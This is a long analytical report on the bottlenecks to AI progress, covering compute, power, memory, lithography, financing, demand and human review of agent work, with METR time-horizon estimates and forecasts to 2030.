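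To check the formula, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share methods, so differences between them should come mostly from compute. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. But most horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off slightly at the top.

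The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this scenario, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If returns to compute are already falling, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late.

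The fixed ratio between compute and horizon fits later data poorly. With compute growing fivefold a year, the formula gives 4.2-fold annual growth in the horizon, less than half the recent rate. The old seven-month trend put a one-week horizon around early 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached it in 2026.

Reinforcement learning is a likely reason, since it gave developers a new way to improve models and at first took little compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of compute. The November update shows no slowdown yet. The paper's main prediction, about what happens when growth in compute slows, remains untested.

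The most questionable assumption is that compute alone limits research. If AI agents can do the work of researchers, algorithms could keep improving quickly even while growth in compute slows. METR studied Anthropic with extensive access and estimated that, by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. According to Naam, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI-assisted research, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, notes that some sceptics make a similar point about compute. Anthropic removed so much data from the public version of the study that outsiders can't settle the dispute. The evidence still supports a strong link between compute and the horizon, but not the exact delays.

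### The cost of a finished task

A model's attempt at a task is cheap compared with an engineer's time, but someone has to check the result and redo the work if it is wrong. If an engineer takes over after one failed attempt, the expected cost is:

cost = attempt + review + (1 − chance of success) × engineer's cost

Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours at $150 an hour, the rate METR uses in its cost comparisons, so doing it by hand costs $450. OpenAI's figures give a rough price for an agent's attempt. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The price is therefore about $53 per agent-hour, and the table assumes that an attempt takes one hour.

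| Case | Success rate | Review time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | – | – | $450 |
| OpenAI's average for 2–4 hour tasks | 46% | 30 minutes | $371 |
| The same, with slower review | 46% | 1 hour | $446 |
| The same, with a free model | 46% | 30 minutes | $318 |
| Code for serving models | 25% | 30 minutes | $466 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 30 minutes | $223 |

The agent saves 18% in the average case, but an extra half hour of review removes nearly all of that saving. A free model would save only another $53. Raising the success rate from 46% to 79% would save $148, so reliability matters more here than the price of computing. Retrying helps less than one might expect, because a model that fails a task once often fails it again.

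Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. Models of similar ability can also differ greatly in price. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found the two models roughly tied in general capability. But on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, OpenAI puts Astra's cost per task at about 5% of Fable's, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at a lower one, so the gap in ordinary use may be smaller.

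People compare better with agents on larger projects. METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People spent about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Agents could spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR calculated that agents would achieve more than people for the same money only below a budget of at most $3,300. The whole project had taken about $250,000 of human effort. Much stronger models have come out since, so the threshold is probably higher now.

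OpenAI's researchers value agents more than the average case in the table would suggest. In a company survey, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep agents for three months. When asked separately about staff, the median respondent would give up 40%. The simple calculation doesn't account for researchers choosing tasks that suit agents or working on something else while the agents run. The survey answers are also hypothetical.

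### Checking, judgement and trust

Someone still has to check what agents produce. At 5.7 agent-days per researcher, agents work about 46 hours for each day the researcher works. If checking took a tenth of that time, it would fill more than half of an eight-hour day. More chips would then mostly add to the unread work, and the researcher's attention would limit the pace.

The best-known controlled trial, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), shows how these costs can cancel out the gains. METR had 16 experienced developers work on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. AI made them 19% slower, although they thought it had made them faster. The early-2025 models are long out of date, and the trial is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, where there is more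 to gain. METR considers a new comparison of the same researchers with and without AI very valuable but hard to organise, so there is no equally good evidence for current models.

The developers' mistake is a reason to be cautious about surveys. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Their answers about backlogs may be more informative, because backlogs are easier to observe than time saved. About 41% said they had more untested hypotheses than before, while 25% said they had fewer. AI had sped up the early stages of research, and work was piling up at the testing stage.

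Agents also need someone to decide what to do. Lee notes that in real workplaces it is often unclear what needs doing, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. OpenAI staff credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and considered themselves better than the models at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one of them was not at all confident that this would last.

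Companies also have to trust the result. Faster, Please! argues that a new record on METR's scale won't by itself persuade large firms to hand over control. Part of the concern is who is responsible when something goes wrong. A firm can buy an agent in an afternoon, but putting it to use takes much longer, as it did with electric motors in factories. The firm has to decide who approves the agent's changes, give it safe access to company systems and reorganise teams around it.

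### From tasks to jobs and the economy

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If programming takes up a share s of an engineer's week and AI makes it k times faster, the engineer's total output rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If a software engineer spends 40% of the week programming and that work becomes ten times faster, output rises by 56%. Even if programming took no time at all, output would rise by 67%, because meetings, planning and review would take as long as before. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them too. An agent that could also reliably plan and check its own work would remove most of this limit, so better judgement in agents may affect jobs more than another doubling of the time horizon on well-defined tasks.

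The effect on the economy is even smaller. If an occupation earned 2% of all wages and its members got 56% more done, total output would rise by roughly 1%, spread over the years it took firms to adapt. A gain of that size is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity.

Jason Furman's assessment for the United States, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), is consistent with this arithmetic. He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, and he calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". So far, then, spending on AI's inputs has affected American output more than the work AI does has.

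## Which input set the pace in each case, and the forecasts to 2030

No single input limited AI throughout the nine cases. The scarcest one changed with the date, the place and the kind of work:

| Case | Dates | Scarcest input | Evidence | What relieved it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and GPT-3 | 2012, 2020 | Labelled pictures, then compute | AlexNet came three years after ImageNet; OpenAI could not afford to retrain GPT-3 | ImageNet; larger clusters | 3 years from usable GPUs to ImageNet; compute then grew about fivefold a year |
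| A run ten times larger than Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Chips | It needed 160,000 H100s; Meta's cluster had 24,000 | More and better chips | About a year |
| Colossus | 2024–26 | Grid power at one site | 8 MW for 100,000 chips | Gas turbines, then the grid | Months for turbines, 12–21 months for the grid |
| Memory chips | Since 2025 | HBM and ordinary DRAM | DRAM price per gigabyte up almost fourfold in a year | New factories | Probably until 2028 or later |
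| China | Since 2022 | Advanced chips and HBM | A nearly finished data centre took 15 months to start | Rented and smuggled chips, better methods | Only partly relieved |
| Human text | Forecast for 2026–32 | None worldwide yet | No sign of chips idle for lack of text | Filtering, repetition, generated text | – |
| Mathematics | 2025–26 | Reliable checks, in other fields | Experts who write and grade tasks earn $111 an hour | Automatic checkers such as Lean | Solved for mathematics only |
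| Running models | 2026 | Anthropic's chips | Usage limits; GPU rents up about 30% | Renting Colossus 1 | A few months |
| Software engineering | 2025–26 | People's time to check the work | An extra half hour of review cancels most of the saving | More reliable models, in part | Not relieved |

Lead times explain most of the last column. Gas turbines can reach a site within months, a large grid connection takes one to two years if the utility is quick, and a new memory factory takes at least two years. Money helped most with the inputs that already had short lead times. xAI spent money to avoid waiting for the grid, and Anthropic spent money to lift its usage limits, but SK Hynix can't soon turn its extra cash into more memory and is returning it to shareholders.

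It also matters whether a shortage is local. Anthropic eased its shortage through a deal for chips that were already running in Memphis, which was fast but added nothing to the world's supply. Memory was short everywhere, so AI companies could get more only by taking it from phone makers or waiting for new factories.

The table lists only famous shortages, so it can't show how often each input runs short. But AI computing kept growing during every shortage in the table. The shortages mostly raised costs or burdened other people, such as phone buyers and the residents of Southaven.

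Training and inference are vulnerable to different shortages. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips for months, so the power available at one site matters. Training also depends on a large supply of text, which inference does not need. Inference can run on a single rack in any data centre, but it needs a lot of memory and enough capacity to meet demand at the busiest hour.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models at once. OpenAI's researchers each run the equivalent of about two agents around the clock. If the 14 million software engineers who use AI every day did the same, they would need about 27 million agents. At the low end of the estimate, that would leave about 6 million for everyone else.

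### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That trend leads to a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 5,000 times Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers concluded that such a run would probably be feasible, and estimated separately how large a run each input would allow:

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
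|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

A run 5,000 times larger doesn't need 5,000 times the power. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much per watt by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

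27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 = 5.6 GW, or roughly 6 GW

Epoch AI expected American data centres to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. One company might control a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into a single training run. That is only slightly more than the forecast run needs, while the central estimate for chips allowed a run 4.5 times larger than the forecast, so Epoch AI expected power to run short first.

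### The latency limit

Latency, the last row of the table, limits training speed however many chips are added. Each training batch needs the parameter updates from the previous one, and within a batch the calculation goes through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Even when many chips share a layer, they need a minimum time to start each multiplication and exchange the results.

Epoch AI put this minimum at 13.7 microseconds per multiplication inside an eight-chip server. A layer needs about eight of these multiplications in a row, so every batch takes at least 110 microseconds per layer. Meta's batches for Llama 3.1 405B took about six seconds each, so the delay hardly mattered.

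Latency would limit training once a model reached 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter and 60 million tokens per batch, training such a model would take 233 million batches. To finish in nine months, each batch could take only a tenth of a second, enough time for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds per layer. Epoch AI assumes that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, which would give a model of this size about 850 layers and make it the largest that a developer could train in nine months. The training run would use 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

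Connections between servers are slower, so the range in the table starts lower, at 3 × 10^30. That is still 15 times the size of the run forecast for 2030. Developers could raise the limit with more direct connections between chips or with larger batches, although beyond a certain size larger batches improve training very little. The estimate doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where training also has to wait while the model generates its answers one token at a time.

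### How the forecast has held up

*AI in 2030*, a later report by Epoch AI (2025) that Google DeepMind commissioned, reaches similar figures. So does the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries.

| | Epoch AI, 2024 | *AI in 2030* | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2030 on current trends | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | about 10^29 FLOP | 10,000 times GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
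| Power for that run | 6 GW | about 10 GW | 4–16 GW |
| Main doubt | power, then chips | investment | investment |

The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be, because the safety report draws partly on Epoch AI's work.

The largest known training runs are roughly on schedule. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 405B would give 6 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2026, and Grok 4 reached 5 × 10^26 in July 2025. But no run larger than Grok 4's is publicly known. If that is still true at the end of 2026, reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 will require growth of about 4.5-fold a year.

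The supply of chips seems to be growing faster than the forecast required. Epoch AI calculated that the 2030 training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. That total tripled in 2025, and it has to grow only 1.5-fold a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2029.

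Power has also grown faster than expected. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel estimated that the United States was adding about 20 GW of capacity in 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate had been that all American data centres would grow by 50 GW by 2030.

A feasible training run may never happen. The forecast assumed that a company would put 80% of its computing power into one run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other development. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers the period of a run and the second a whole year. But if developers continue to get more from experiments than from one enormous run, the largest run will fall well short of what chips and power allow.

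### Power or chips

Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks that chips are now the main limit and that the United States can solve its power problem. Large, efficient gas turbines have the longest delivery times, but data centres can use other equipment. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment, and developers can also use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Although many of these options cost more, doubling the price of power would raise the hourly cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to about $1.50.

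Colossus supports this view of the cost, but it also supports the main objection, that neighbours and courts can stop a power station that a developer can easily afford. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is small next to AI investment of almost $1 trillion a year, although it leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

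Patel expects ASML's EUV lithography machines to become the limit on chip production by 2028 or 2029. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 of the most advanced logic wafers, and each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. Memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million passes. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. Supplying a gigawatt of chips each year therefore takes roughly 3.5 machines.

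ASML can make about 70 machines in 2026 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. Patel estimates that this would bring the world's total to about 700, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The 3.5 machines needed to make one gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished one-gigawatt data centre costs around $50 billion. AI companies could therefore easily afford more machines, but ASML's suppliers can't expand quickly. For example, a small, highly specialised workforce at the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors.

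Even this limit would allow fast growth. Patel puts current additions at 20 to 30 GW a year, which would have to grow 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year to reach 200 GW in 2030. If chips also do 40% more computation per watt each year, the computing power of new chips could grow 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year, a little below the 2.7-fold growth that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The ceiling could be lower, because some of the machines make chips for phones and PCs, or higher, because the machines are getting faster.

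Much of the disagreement is therefore about when each input is the limit. Power is usually the limit for a developer that wants a gigawatt at one site next year. Memory limits the whole industry until about 2028. After that, the most likely limit is advanced logic wafers and the lithography machines needed to make them. Epoch AI partly anticipated this in its 2024 forecast, which described power as easier to expand than chip production, given three to five years' notice.

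### Running out of other people's chips

Leading developers can grow faster than the world's supply of chips as long as they keep taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that they will eventually be unable to increase their share further.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If both rates continue, the two companies' share rises by a third each year:

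share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

| End of | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The projections in the later columns can't all hold. If the five largest developers had 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and all grew at the same pace, they would reach 80% by the middle of 2028. But Google and Meta own about a third of that compute, and they won't give all of it to rivals.

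From then on, the leading developers can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To sustain fourfold growth, investment in AI would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Annual doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, perhaps 7% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

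The same problem affects the forecast in *AI in 2030*, in which the largest runs grow 4–5-fold a year and total capacity grows only 2.3-fold. The report treats this as feasible because a single run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity. But at those rates that share would roughly double each year and exceed 70% after five years. If capacity instead tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the share would reach only about 19%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on total chip production.

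The argument is sound, but the date is uncertain because the estimates for individual developers are rough. The argument predicts a slowdown rather than a halt. Chips last for years, so even constant spending would add to the stock, and developers could keep improving their methods.

### Capital and demand

Large companies already find it hard to pay for investment on this scale out of their profits. Epoch AI finds that it takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more on operations and investment than they take in.

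So far, lenders have financed the spending that AI companies' revenue doesn't cover. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

Most of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, lenders can recover money by selling the chips. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has agreed to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if the company that rents them on Anthropic's behalf stops paying.

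Interest rates give some idea of how lenders see the risk. The main part of the debt that Broadcom guarantees pays 5.75%, and the part without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because holders of the guaranteed debt are also repaid first. On the $24 billion that pays the lower rate, the difference comes to $660 million a year, which Anthropic could afford. The guarantee probably helped more by persuading cautious lenders to lend at all.

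Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the evidence supports that for the next year or two. But the guarantees come from companies that depend on the same boom. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic's revenue, the resale value of its chips and Broadcom's profits would fall together. This exposure is growing. The Signal (2026) reports that Nvidia will guarantee about $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power payments for an 8 GW site in Ohio.

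There are reasons to doubt that demand will last. Bengio and colleagues note that many companies struggle to adopt AI and that consumers' trust in it is low on average. If revenue disappoints, developers may cut investment, and compute would then grow much more slowly. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that points to another risk, that customers may want AI but not the most expensive models.

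The revenue figures are much better than the doubters would have expected. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) finds that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and spent $6.8 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its spending. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about 1.7 times its compute spending. Its revenue growth had slowed to 45% a quarter by then, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

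Doubts about demand can also cause a shortage of chips later. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute. Patel describes the same caution in the supply chain, where each company plans for less than its customers say they need. If three suppliers in a row each plan for 80% of what their customer orders, the last builds enough for only 51% of the original demand. Planning this way helps a company avoid a loss if demand falls but leaves everyone short if it doesn't.

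### How economists model a bottleneck

How much one scarce input matters depends on how easily others can replace it. Economists often express this with a single equation. For two equally important inputs x and y, both starting at 1, it can take this form:

output = [(x^ρ + y^ρ) / 2]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (the Greek letter rho) describes how easily the inputs replace each other. Suppose x grows tenfold and y stays the same:

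| How the inputs combine | ρ | Output after x grows tenfold | Output if x grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, like chips and power at one site | minus infinity | 1 | 1 |
| Weak substitutes | −1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Moderate substitutes | close to 0 | 3.2 | no limit at 0 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 5.5 | no limit |

The second row gives the same results as the earlier formula for a software engineer's output, if programming takes up half the week. Cunningham and colleagues use an equivalent formula to show why progress can come in spurts. If AI speeds up only some parts of AI research, overall progress jumps at first and then stalls, because the other parts now take up nearly all the time.

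Forecasters who agree about the supply of every input can therefore still disagree about the result. Substitution usually becomes easier with time, so bottlenecks should be tighter next year than in 2030. Nobody has a reliable value of ρ for AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to measure whether more researchers can replace chips for experiments have been inconclusive.

### What could change the outlook

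AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips or power. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that each extra point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient, which takes roughly 15% more research effort. Progress therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

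The evidence suggests the actual gain is smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, or about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Such self-reports tend to be too high, but the gain per point appears to be rising, and the models have improved considerably since that survey.

Forecasters were sceptical of a sudden acceleration before most of this evidence existed. In a 2025 pilot study cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Generalist forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

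The safety report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress continues, AI systems can do many professional tasks that take people a month. In METR's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra could already do tasks that take people about a week. Going from a week to a month takes two doublings, or 7 to 14 months at the rates METR has measured. AI could therefore reach the month level by early 2028 on tidy, checkable tasks, though it may take much longer on messier work.

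A second possibility is a way to do the arithmetic in far fewer operations. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the method OpenAI published in October 2026, which multiplies two very large n × n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, compared with about n^3 for the ordinary method. Going by the exponents alone, matrices 16,000 numbers wide would need about 1,400 times fewer operations.

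The real gain at that size could be zero, because the exponent describes only how the work grows with n. A method's constant factor can be so large that it saves work only on matrices too big for any computer to hold. Earlier methods with exponents of about 2.37 had this problem. A usable version would also need to run on existing chips without building up rounding errors.

If engineers could solve these problems, the method would help most with training and reading long prompts. It would do little for writing answers, where speed depends mainly on how fast chips can get data from memory. The memory shortage would then matter even more, while existing chips could train far larger models.

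Developers can also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model reliably act as its developers intend). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

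The training delay has a small direct effect. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors haven't stopped.

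A long pause by every leading developer would slow progress more than any of the shortages in the nine cases has. But chip factories and power stations would probably keep expanding during the pause, at least if investors expected it to end. Developers would have far more computing power when they resumed, and could make up some of the lost time.
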